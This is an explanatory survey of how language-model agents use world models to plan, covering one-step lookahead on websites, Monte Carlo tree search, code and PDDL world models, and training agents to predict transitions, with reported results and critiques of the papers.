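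Using these scores to choose among several candidate plans produced smaller gains, from 90.2% to 93.0% success for the model that infers its actions and from 66.6% to 67.3% for the other. The score was misleading when a robot got stuck, because a motionless scene is easy to predict. A text agent that kept typing invalid commands could similarly get a high score, because its world model would correctly predict "Nothing happens" every time.

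## How does an agent choose an action with predicted states?

The most common method is *lookahead*, in which the agent predicts the results of several candidate actions, compares them, and carries out only the best one. The agent starts with actions it could take now, rather than describing a desired state and inferring an action that leads there.

### The loop

At each step, the agent has a task g and the current observation o.

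1. A language model proposes k candidate actions, a₁ to aₖ.
2. The world model predicts the observation ôᵢ that each action aᵢ would produce.
3. A *value function* V scores each prediction by how close it brings the agent to completing the task. This is usually another prompt to a language model.
4. The environment runs the action with the highest score, and the loop starts again from the real observation.

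The chosen action is therefore

a* = argmaxᵢ V(g, o, aᵢ, ôᵢ)

Suppose a customer wants a waterproof sneaker in size 9. The agent has found the right shoe, but the page has size 7 selected. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate action | Correct prediction | Score | With one wrong prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click "buy now" | The shop orders size 7. | 0.1 | The shop asks for a size before taking the order. | 0.9 |
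| click "size 9" | Size 9 is selected. | 0.8 | Size 9 is selected. | 0.8 |
| click "back to search" | A list of ten sneakers appears. | 0.3 | A list of ten sneakers appears. | 0.3 |

With correct predictions, the agent selects size 9 and can buy the shoe at the next step, but with the wrong prediction it buys size 7. The mistake is reasonable because many real shops ask for a size. The other two predictions are still right.

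Many other prediction errors would not have changed the agent's choice. Even if half of the products in the predicted search results had been made up, the agent would still have clicked "size 9" as long as the score for going back stayed below 0.8. If no score is off by more than ε, the chosen action's true score is at most 2ε below that of the best available action. The gap reaches 2ε only if the chosen action's score is ε too high and the best action's score is ε too low.

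Proposing more candidate actions makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but also that a bad one gets too high a score. If each bad candidate independently has a 5% chance of outscoring the best action, the agent chooses a bad action about 10% of the time when there are two bad candidates and 54% of the time when there are fifteen.

### One step ahead on the web

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a baseline for R-WoM. The basic version of WebDreamer prompts GPT-4o for every step. The model samples several actions, removes the irrelevant ones, and briefly describes what each remaining action would change. It then rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). Each action's score is the average over several predictions and ratings, so three ratings of "complete" and two of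 "on track" would give 0.8.

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, which uses copies of three websites, and on Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live, which use real websites. The table gives success rates in per cent. GPT-4o chooses the actions in every row.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
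| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Search on the site itself | 26.2 | – | – |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 3.1 million web interactions. To collect these, a program clicked and typed on random websites, and a larger model described how each action changed the screenshot. Without this training, Qwen2-VL-7B's predictions did not help on two of the three benchmarks. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent completed only five more tasks with GPT-4o's predictions.

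The last row shows a tree-search agent that Koh and colleagues built in 2024. It tries actions on the website itself and goes back when a path looks unpromising, so it reads real pages instead of predictions. To go back, it has to reset the site and repeat all the actions that led to the earlier page. It solved slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but took much longer. On the shopping site, an average task took 88 seconds without lookahead, 179 seconds with WebDreamer and 786 seconds with tree search.

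WebDreamer's predictions seem to account for most of its improvement. Gu and colleagues tested whether the improvement came instead from giving GPT-4o a second chance to consider its options. They removed the predictions and had the model score the candidate actions directly, which helped only a little.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2024) measured how much an agent could gain from perfect predictions. GPT-4o had to pick the right action from ten candidates in WebArena. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the real page that each action led to, so it still chose wrongly in about a quarter of cases when it knew the outcomes.

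The models were poor at predicting those outcomes themselves. Four models from 2024 had to choose which of two similar pages would follow an action, and they were right 55% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance but got 81% right in a similar test by Mei and colleagues, so the result may depend heavily on the prompt and on how similar the pages are.

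Chae and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a world model. They collected about 14,000 transitions by having GPT-4o-mini attempt 870 invented tasks in WebArena. A program matched the elements of each page with those of the next and listed what had been added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned the list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict. They fine-tuned a second Llama model as the value function, training it to predict the fraction of the task completed, so step 3 of a 10-step solution counted as 0.3.

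In WebArena, using the world model raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. Searching on the live site raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. An average task took 140 seconds with the world model and 748 with live search. The world model's API cost was also 6.8 times lower, but Chae and colleagues attribute that difference to the search agent's use of images.

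They then varied what the value function could read, using GPT-4o-mini on 200 of the tasks:

| What the value function reads about each action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 18.0% |
| The action and a change predicted by GPT-4o-mini without training | 17.5% |
| The action and a whole page predicted by a trained model | 14.5% |
| The action and a change predicted by a trained model | 22.0% |

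Predictions helped only when they came from a trained model and described just what changed on the page. Whole-page predictions did worse than no predictions. The best version completed only eight more tasks than the version without predictions, so the ranking of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

The improvement also depended on the website. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map site but only from 18.8% to 19.3% in the shop, where the model would have to know which products a search returns. When Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions, 42% contained things that didn't exist, such as products the store doesn't sell. In another 26%, the model misunderstood how a page works, for example by expecting a search to succeed even though the agent had typed the new keyword after the old one without deleting it. A further 24% were true but too vague to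 be useful.

On Mind2Web, the world model helped less when the test tasks differed more from the training data. Adding it to an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the success rate from 15.3% to 25.4% on new tasks, from 6.2% to 8.5% on new websites, and from 9.5% to 10.1% in new subject areas.

### Why looking further ahead didn't help

WebDreamer can also predict two or three steps ahead. Gu and colleagues found that this still beat having no lookahead but did worse than predicting a single step. Compounding error was part of the reason, but the main reason was how the language model chose later actions. To predict a second step, the model has to choose an action on a page it has only predicted. It tended to choose whatever would complete the task, even if the predicted page had no button for that action.

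In the sneaker example, the model might predict that going back to the search results leads to a list of ten sneakers. It might then simulate clicking on one in size 9 for half the price, even though the prediction didn't include such a shoe. If every first action can lead to a simulated success, the actions' scores become nearly equal and no longer help the agent choose.

A program that lists the permitted actions in each predicted state would prevent this. Listing them is difficult on the open web but easy in puzzles with fixed rules, where researchers first made deeper searches work.

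### Tree search

With four possible actions at each step, there are already 4,096 sequences of six actions. *Monte Carlo tree search* explores only some of them and spends most of its effort on the most promising ones. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. It then repeats four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the current state and follows branches down the tree until it reaches a state it hasn't explored further.
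2. Expansion. It adds several possible actions from that state and predicts the state each one leads to.
3. Simulation. It continues from one of the new states, choosing actions and predicting their results, until it reaches the goal or a length limit.
4. Back-propagation. It uses the rewards along this path to update the estimated value of every action on it.

During selection, the program needs to balance actions that have done well against actions it has rarely tried. The usual rule, called UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

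Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a there, and w sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has visited a state 10 times. It tried action A 7 times, with an estimated value of 0.6, and action B 3 times, with an estimated value of 0.5. With w = 1, A gets 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and B gets 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. The search tries B next, despite its lower estimated value, because it has tried B fewer times.

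In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) combined this algorithm with a language model in a system called Reasoning via Planning. They tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player stacks blocks in a required order. A program lists the valid moves, and LLaMA-33B predicts how each move changes the blocks. The system searches only through predicted states and outputs a finished plan.

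The reward for a move has two terms. The first is the log probability that the language model assigns to the move before predicting its result. The second grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state satisfies, with a very large bonus for satisfying all of them. For other problems, Hao and colleagues used different terms, such as how often repeated predictions agree, or the probability of "Yes" when they ask the model whether a step is correct.

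The table gives the share of problems solved, by the minimum number of moves required:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes a plan directly | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, and one correct plan is enough | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes a plan directly | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with tree search, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with tree search, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

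The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. In one problem, the model first proposed putting the orange block on the red one, which satisfied one goal but blocked another. The search tried other orders and found a plan that satisfied both.

But the search also had an advantage over the other methods because a program listed the valid moves and compared each predicted state with the goal. If the model predicts the wrong position for a block, a plan can appear to reach the goal when it doesn't.

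In a larger test with Llama-2 70B and ten rounds of search, Hao and colleagues raised the success rate from 5% to 51%. With search, the model solved 74% of six-move problems but only 9% of the longest ones, which took twelve moves.

These models are long out of date, but the 2026 survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* still discusses Reasoning via Planning alongside newer methods. Later work has had to deal with the number of predictions the method needs. If the model predicts four states during expansion and three more during simulation in each of 20 rounds, one plan takes 140 predictions. This is one reason to have the language model write a program that computes transitions instead. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), which tries to reduce the tokens such searches use, ran Reasoning via Planning with Claude models on only ten Blocksworld problems because of API costs.

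### Searching for hidden objects

In Blocksworld every block is visible to the model, but in a household the locations of objects may be unknown. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) introduced LLM-MCTS for the household case. The paper's tasks involve moving objects around VirtualHome, a simulated apartment with hundreds of objects.

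The language model has two roles. The first is to say where an object is likely to be. If the program asks ten times and gets "fridge" six times, "kitchen table" three times and "pantry" once, the search treats these as probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each round of the search then assumes one arrangement drawn from those probabilities. The second role is to suggest what to do next, also by answering many times. The frequency of each suggestion, written π̂(a | h), guides the selection step, which picks the action with the highest value of

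Q(h, a) + c · π̂(a | h) · √N(h) / (N(h, a) + 1)

where h is the history and c is a constant. The search therefore tries the model's favourite actions first, but gradually turns to others if the favourites do badly.

Wizwand's benchmark page *Embodied Task Planning on VirtualHome Novel Apartment (Unseen)* lists Zhao and colleagues' scores in an unfamiliar apartment. LLM-MCTS with GPT-3.5 completed 82.9% of simple tasks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-3.5 chose actions directly. On the hardest set of new tasks, which combine several goals, LLM-MCTS completed 38.8% and GPT-3.5 alone completed 6.9%.

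As a general rule for when prediction and search should beat choosing an action directly, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how much information each requires. Their conference slides use flight planning as an example. Choosing directly requires the best next stop for every pair of current city and destination, while searching requires only the list of direct flights, from which a search algorithm can work out the route. With 100 cities and ten direct flights from each, the policy needs 9,900 facts and the world model needs 1,000.

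Later results on similar tasks were modest. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines the simulated results with a separate estimate of each action's value to make the estimates less noisy. The method's success rate on combined VirtualHome tasks was 20.7%, compared with 10.3% for the standard algorithm. An attempt counted as a success only if it finished within ten steps.

### Checking a single action

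To use less computation, an agent can act normally and consult the world model only before important actions. *From Word to World* (Li et al.) tested this in WebShop, where a purchase ends the episode, so the agent can't correct a mistaken one. When the agent is about to buy something, the world model predicts whether the purchase will complete the task. If so, the agent buys it; otherwise, it keeps shopping. The table gives success rates in per cent for different limits on the number of checks.

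| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

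Every agent did better with checks, but most improved only slightly. GPT-5's best improvement was less than three percentage points, or about five tasks if the test used 200. More checks didn't always help. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks changing the history the agent reads, which changes its behaviour. They recommend between two and ten checks.

An example with round numbers shows what such a gate can and can't do. Suppose 60 of 100 intended purchases are right, and the gate passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones:

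| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Blocked | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the gate, 87% of completed purchases (54 of 62) are right, up from 60% without it. But the gate also blocks a tenth of the right purchases. If the agent gives up whenever it is blocked, only 54 customers get what they wanted, instead of 60. To make up the difference, the agent has to go on to find the right product in at least 6 of the 38 blocked cases, or 16%. The benefit therefore depends on the agent as well as the world model. A weak agent such as GPT-4o-mini may not find a better product after a purchase is blocked.

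An agent can also use a prediction to revise its action. Chae and colleagues tried this on WebArena's map site by showing GPT-4o-mini the predicted result of its action and asking it to improve the action if necessary. The success rate rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%, far below the 22.3% the agent reached when it used the same world model to compare several candidate actions.

### World model predictive paths

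In October 2026, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, adapted a method from robot control that samples many possible movements and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. Their agent proposes up to eight actions and predicts the next observation for each. A language model then assigns every candidate a cost Cᵢ from 0 to 100, based on likely progress, useful information and whether the prediction is believable. A formula turns the costs into weights:

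wᵢ = e^(−Cᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(−Cⱼ/λ)

With λ = 10, costs of 20, 30 and 60 give weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A larger λ makes the weights more equal. Another language-model call then takes the predictions and weights as input and selects the final action, which can be any of the candidates or a new one. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, this call selected a candidate with the highest weight about 80% of the time.

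The agent also learns from experience without changing the model's parameters. It stores lessons about which actions worked, along with real transitions and rules for the world model, and retrieves the relevant ones at each step.

Lu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best possible one. On the 0–100 scale, its expected excess cost is at most

δ + Δ + 2ε + λ · ln N

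Here Δ is the gap between the best candidate and the best possible action, ε is the largest error in the predicted costs, N is the number of candidates, and δ is how much the final decision adds to the weighted average cost of the candidates. The formula separates three possible failures: the agent doesn't think of a good action, misjudges the results, or doesn't act on good predictions. The guarantee is weak because with λ = 10 and eight candidates, the last term alone is 20.8 points.

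The table compares the method's success rates with those of ReAct, a standard agent that reasons briefly and then acts without lookahead. The rates are percentages, with one attempt per task.

| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, predictive paths | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, predictive paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 20.1 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
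| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 56.7 |

Comparing candidates accounts for little of the large improvement in ALFWorld. With one candidate per step, Gemma already reached 60.4% in ALFWorld and 43.3% in ScienceWorld. Increasing the number from one to eight added seven solved tasks in ALFWorld and three in ScienceWorld, and a further increase to sixteen lowered both scores slightly.

Memory doesn't explain most of the improvement either, because Gemma reached 56.7% in ALFWorld without it. Lu and colleagues didn't test their agent with the predictions removed, so some of the gain may come from the agent's prompts. The ReAct baseline with Gemma also looks unusually weak. In five attempts at each task, it never succeeded at cleaning, heating or cooling an object, although it completed nearly all the simple pick-up tasks. This suggests a systematic problem, such as using the wrong command,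 which more detailed instructions might have fixed.

The method makes up to 12 model calls before each action: two to propose candidates, eight to predict results, one to score them and one to decide. It makes at least one more call after the action to record what the agent learned. On the same hardware, each step took 6.72 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for ReAct.

### When is it better to just act?

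The ReAct agent could take 13 steps in the time that predictive paths take for one. If it were looking for an apple, it could open many of the cupboards in that time. The benchmark limits each attempt to 30 steps but doesn't limit computing time, so its results don't reflect this trade-off. In a real system where commands run quickly and do no harm, trying them is often faster and more accurate than predicting their results.

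In both web studies, searching the live site also gave higher success rates than searching with predictions, but it was slower because of the repeated resets. It requires a copy of the site that the agent can reset. Gu and colleagues point out that on a real website, an agent can't undo a submitted order or the creation of an account by resetting.

When an action is irreversible, a mistake does more harm than wasting a step, so the agent's choice should account for that harm. In the gate example, count each right purchase as 1 and each wrong one as −c. Without the gate, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4c. With the gate, if the agent gives up when blocked, it is 0.54 − 0.08c. The gate is better if c is above 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. So the check is worth making if a wrong purchase does even a fifth as much harm as a right one does good, as long as the prediction takes little compute. WebShop's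 scores count only successes, which amounts to setting c to zero, so they understate the value of avoiding bad purchases.

An agent can combine the two approaches by exploring when it can undo its actions and predicting outcomes only before a step it can't undo. Before buying a flight, for example, it can open the fare conditions to check whether the ticket is refundable, which is more reliable than predicting this with a world model. The agent has to recognise irreversible steps in advance, which is difficult because a button labelled "Continue" may open another form or place the order.

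## When should the language model write a program for the transitions instead?

A language model can write a program that computes transitions instead of predicting each one itself. Tree search, which can need more than a hundred predictions for a single plan, then runs this program instead of calling the language model.

Opening a container in a simulated household shows the difference. Asked to predict the reply to "open fridge 1", a language model might write "You open the fridge 1. In it, you see a lettuce 1." Asked for a program, it might write this Python function:

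```python
def open_container(state, container):
    # Precondition: the agent is there and the container is closed
    if state["agent_at"] != container or state["is_open"][container]:
        return state, "Nothing happens."
    # Effect: the container is now open
    new_state = copy.deepcopy(state)
    new_state["is_open"][container] = True
    items = ", ".join(state["contents"][container])
    return new_state, f"You open the {container}. In it, you see {items}."
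```

The function works for every fridge, drawer and cupboard, and it always gives the same result for the same state. But it can list a container's contents only if the state already includes them, so it can't predict what is in a fridge the agent has never opened.

The language model can also write the rule in a planning language. The most common one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language:

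```
(:action open
  :parameters (?c - container)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?c) (closed ?c))
  :effect (and (open ?c) (not (closed ?c))))
```

Standard planning software can read such rules and search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

### Draft, test and repair

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs for ten games. They invented four of the games so that the model couldn't have seen their code in training. The procedure has four steps:

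1. An agent plays five games with random moves and records them.
2. The language model reads the rules and the recordings. It then writes functions that compute the next state, the legal moves, the rewards and what each player sees.
3. A test program runs these functions on each recorded state and action, and compares the results with what really happened.
4. If a test fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or the model has used up its 500 calls.

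The system keeps several versions of the program. It usually repairs one that passes many tests or that it has rarely tried to repair, so it doesn't keep working on one bad draft.

In card games, the planner also has to estimate the hidden cards. The language model writes an *inference function*, which proposes a history of the game that fits what the player has seen. To test this function, the system replays the history in the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. A match shows that the history is possible, but not how probable it is.

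Lehrach and colleagues then tested the finished programs on 10,000 new transitions per game:

| Game | Tests passed | Average calls to write the program |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and two invented board games | 100% | 2–5 |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 17 |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 144 |
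| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500 |

The researchers suggest that gin rummy was hard because its scoring has many stages. (The paper's text gives 79% for this game, but its table gives 74.6%.)

### How well do agents play with these programs?

The agent ran 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search in the generated program for each move. Lehrach and colleagues report that it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

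Many of these wins were forfeits, because Gemini made illegal moves and the system didn't tell players which moves were legal. Forfeits account for all 200 wins in backgammon and 189 of 200 in the invented chess game. Connect Four is better evidence that the search itself helped, since the agent won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. In gin rummy, Gemini forfeited almost every game, while the agent with the faulty program did slightly worse than a player making random moves.

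A stricter test is to have the agent with the generated program play against one that runs the same search algorithm on the game's real code. The two agents were about equally strong in Connect Four and the invented chess game, but the one with the generated program lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon. This contradicts the paper's statement that neither agent clearly won in any of the fully visible games. The cause is unclear, but the backgammon program failed a few tests, and rare errors can have serious consequences.

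### Mistakes that the tests miss

The tests can catch a missing rule only if the rule matters in one of the recorded games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this with GPT-5.4 models and a small chess-like game in which the player with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves. This rule decides about half of the games between competent players, but only 2.5% of random games.

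If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the probability that it affects none of N recorded games is (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.025, this probability is about 36% for 40 games and 0.6% for 200.

Aguilar Martín deliberately left the rule out of the written instructions and had GPT-5.4 mini write 20 programs, each with its own set of recorded games. For ten programs, no recorded game depended on the rule, and nine of those ten passed every test. None of the other ten did. Agents using the nine programs that passed won 34.5% of their games against an agent with the true rules, counting draws as half a win, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both agents had the true rules.

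More recordings made the error easier to detect but didn't fix it. In 120 attempts with 40, 120 or 200 initial games, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.4 mini wrote the missing rule, even though the larger sets almost certainly contained examples of it. When the written instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed the tests and their agents won 47.1% of games. These models could translate the rule into code but couldn't infer it from examples, though newer models may do better.

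Testing on situations that a good player reaches also helps. In another game, a deliberately faulty inference function passed tests from 2,000 random games, but the player using it then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player revealed four errors.

In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) describe a similar problem in visual control tasks. A program that a language model has repeatedly repaired often predicts single steps correctly while using the wrong physical law. They therefore generate several programs and choose the one that best predicts longer sequences it hasn't seen. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, every transition can be checked. Aguilar Martín compared a program with the real game on all 16,167 possible transitions and found no errors that would affect play.

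### Planning rules from descriptions

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 language models could write PDDL rules from descriptions of 101 planning problems. Each description explained what each action was for, such as moving a robot from one place to another, but left out its preconditions and effects, which the model had to work out. A program then compared the model's answer with the original PDDL file.

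DeepSeek-R1 did best. On its first attempt, 72.3% of its files were valid PDDL, and its F1 scores were 57.6 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. It then had up to three chances to correct its syntax errors, which raised the share of valid files to 89.1% and the F1 scores to 65.0 and 67.3.

These corrections don't seem to have improved the rules themselves. The averages appear to count every invalid file as zero. If so, the F1 for preconditions among valid files was about 80 before the corrections (57.6 / 0.723) and 73 afterwards (65.0 / 0.891). The corrections made more files valid, but the newly valid files had worse rules. This makes sense because a syntax checker can detect a missing bracket but not a missing precondition, such as the robot needing a free hand.

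Hu and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most came from missing preconditions or effects. Models did better when the description stated preconditions and effects explicitly, which fits Aguilar Martín's finding. The F1 scores may be somewhat too low, because a correct rule can lose points for differing from the original file. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

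Asking another language model to check the rules didn't work well either. Its judgments barely agreed with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.10, where 0 means no more agreement than chance).

### Rules that overrule the language model

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model predicts whether an action will succeed, and a set of short Python rules can overrule it. If the action is predicted to fail, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, then proposes another action.

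A language model produces the rules by reading recorded transitions, describing in English when actions fail, and translating these descriptions into code. The system discards rules that make wrong predictions. It then repeatedly picks the rule that corrects the most of the language model's remaining errors, and stops when no rule corrects any of them.

The resulting rules can be patchy. In ALFWorld, one rule requires the agent to be at the fridge before opening it, and another requires the same for drawers. No such rule covers cupboards, so the system relies on the language model's own prediction for those. Someone reading the code can see this gap and fix it with one general rule, like the function above.

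With GPT-3.5-Instruct, the agent completed 98% of 134 ALFWorld tasks after four rounds of learning. The standard ReAct agent completed 74%, and the previous version of WALL-E completed 95%. But not all the learned rules describe the environment. One marks "go to" as a failure if the agent has already searched that place without finding the object it needs. ALFWorld would allow the move, so this rule is search advice, and some of the agent's success may come from such advice.

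Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of the components in Mars, a game similar to Minecraft that changes familiar rules. For example, making a table may require diamonds. The reward mainly counts achievements:

| Set-up | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 3.6 |
| Agent with a language model as world model | 3.8 |
| Agent with the learned rules in its own prompt | 5.5 |
| Agent with a language model and learned rules as world model | 6.7 |

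Without the rules, the language model's predictions were almost useless, probably because they followed the ordinary game. The learned knowledge corrected 92.3% of its wrong predictions. However, the rules can't represent chance. For example, gathering resources at night in Mars often fails because of hostile creatures, but the system usually learns that it always fails.

### Choosing between code and prediction

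In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues recommend code when the environment has fixed rules that a program can express, as games and many software tools do. A correct program avoids compounding error and is fast enough to make deep search practical. With a language model instead, choosing one move would take almost 17 minutes if it required 1,000 simulations and each needed only a single one-second call.

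Programs work less well when the content is open-ended. No short set of rules can predict what a search engine will return or how a customer will answer a question. A program also needs the state in a fixed format, which text environments rarely provide. Zhou and colleagues had to write scripts that turned ALFWorld's replies into records of where the agent is, what it holds and what it has found.

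Programs and language models also fail differently. If the `open_container` function didn't check where the agent was, the search would find plans that open the fridge from across the room. Every such plan would fail, and running the program again would give the same wrong answer. A language model might make this mistake only some of the time. If it is wrong in 20% of independent predictions, a majority vote of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But its errors are often not independent, because the model may lack the same fact each time. A program's errors are easier to reproduce, and correcting a rule fixes all the errors it caused.

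A program can also call a language model for the parts that are hard to write as rules. One of WALL-E 2.0's rules checks whether the agent has a good enough tool to mine stone by having a language model judge whether each tool is better than a wooden pickaxe. Nobody has to list every tool, but the model's answer may be wrong in a game that changes familiar rules.

Li and colleagues consider combining code with language models underexplored. In a simulated shop, for example, a program could track the selected size, the basket and the price, while a language model writes the search results. The program would need to save those results so that the same products appear when the agent goes back.

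## Does learning to predict transitions make the agent itself better?

Predicting transitions can also help while an agent is still in training. The agent's own language model can learn to predict transitions while it learns to act. It still learns to act from real results, so a wrong prediction does little harm. Alternatively, the agent can practise on the predictions of a separate world model instead of in the environment, but it can then learn habits that only work in the world model.

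### Extra lessons from the same attempts

GRPO learns nothing from a task that the agent fails every time. But over eight attempts of 50 commands each, the agent has also seen 400 examples of what a command does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, use such transitions to train the agent's own model in both directions. Each update reduces a joint loss:

L = L_RL + λ_SP(t) · L_SP + λ_ID(t) · L_ID

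L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_SP and L_ID are the losses given earlier for state prediction (predicting the next observation) and inverse dynamics (inferring the action). All three train the same network. The prompts also include the task and the two most recent steps. The inverse prompt lists the permitted commands in random order, so the model only has to pick one. EnvRL uses the inferred commands only to compute L_ID, whereas ActFirst-OPD runs them to collect new attempts.

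The weights λ_SP and λ_ID both shrink during training:

λ(t) = λ₀ · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current update and T is the total number of updates, which was 150. With λ₀ = 0.2, the weight is 0.17 after a quarter of training, 0.1 halfway through and 0 at the end. The agent therefore learns about the environment mainly at the start and later learns mostly from the reward. The extra training needs no new attempts, so it adds only 1.6 seconds to an update in which acting takes 155 seconds.

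The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three training runs. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that assigns credit more finely within an attempt.

| Agent and algorithm | ALFWorld, RL only | ALFWorld, EnvRL | WebShop, RL only | WebShop, EnvRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 77.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 67.0 ± 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 91.8 ± 3.5 | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 74.2 ± 3.7 |
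| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 66.1 ± 3.7 | 68.6 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 94.5 ± 4.0 | 75.2 ± 3.8 | 76.3 ± 4.7 |

Only the 10-point gain in WebShop is large compared with the variation between runs. The 4.6-point gain in ALFWorld is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. However, all eight comparisons favour EnvRL, which would happen only 1 time in 256 if each were a coin toss. Most of the small model's ALFWorld gain with GRPO came from tasks that involve cooling an object (59.7% to 76.8%) or moving two objects (53.5% to 71.9%).

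The average gain was 6.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models already encode more knowledge of such environments. If so, the benefit may be even smaller for the much larger models now used in most agents.

### Which direction helps more?

Wang and colleagues also trained the small model with only one of the two lessons:

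| Lessons added | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| State prediction only | 73.5 | 89.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| Inverse dynamics only | 71.9 | 86.3 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| Both | 77.4 | 91.8 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

Removing state prediction hurts the agent's performance more than removing inverse dynamics in ALFWorld, but less in WebShop. According to the researchers, ALFWorld's replies reveal the command, so inferring it teaches the agent little. WebShop's pages are cluttered, so the agent benefits from learning which details reveal its action.

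Leakage would explain only part of the table. It would explain why training on inverse dynamics alone did nothing in ALFWorld. But if the agent learned nothing from that training, adding it to state prediction shouldn't have helped either, and it raised success by 3.9 points with GRPO and 2.5 with GiGPO. In WebShop, training on either task alone provided most of the gain.

The difference between the two single-lesson versions is also only 1.5 to 3 points, and the paper reports no spread for these runs. The order is the same with both algorithms, which is some evidence that the difference is real. Deleting the sentence in ALFWorld's replies that repeats the command would test the researchers' explanation directly. If they are right, inverse dynamics should then become more useful.

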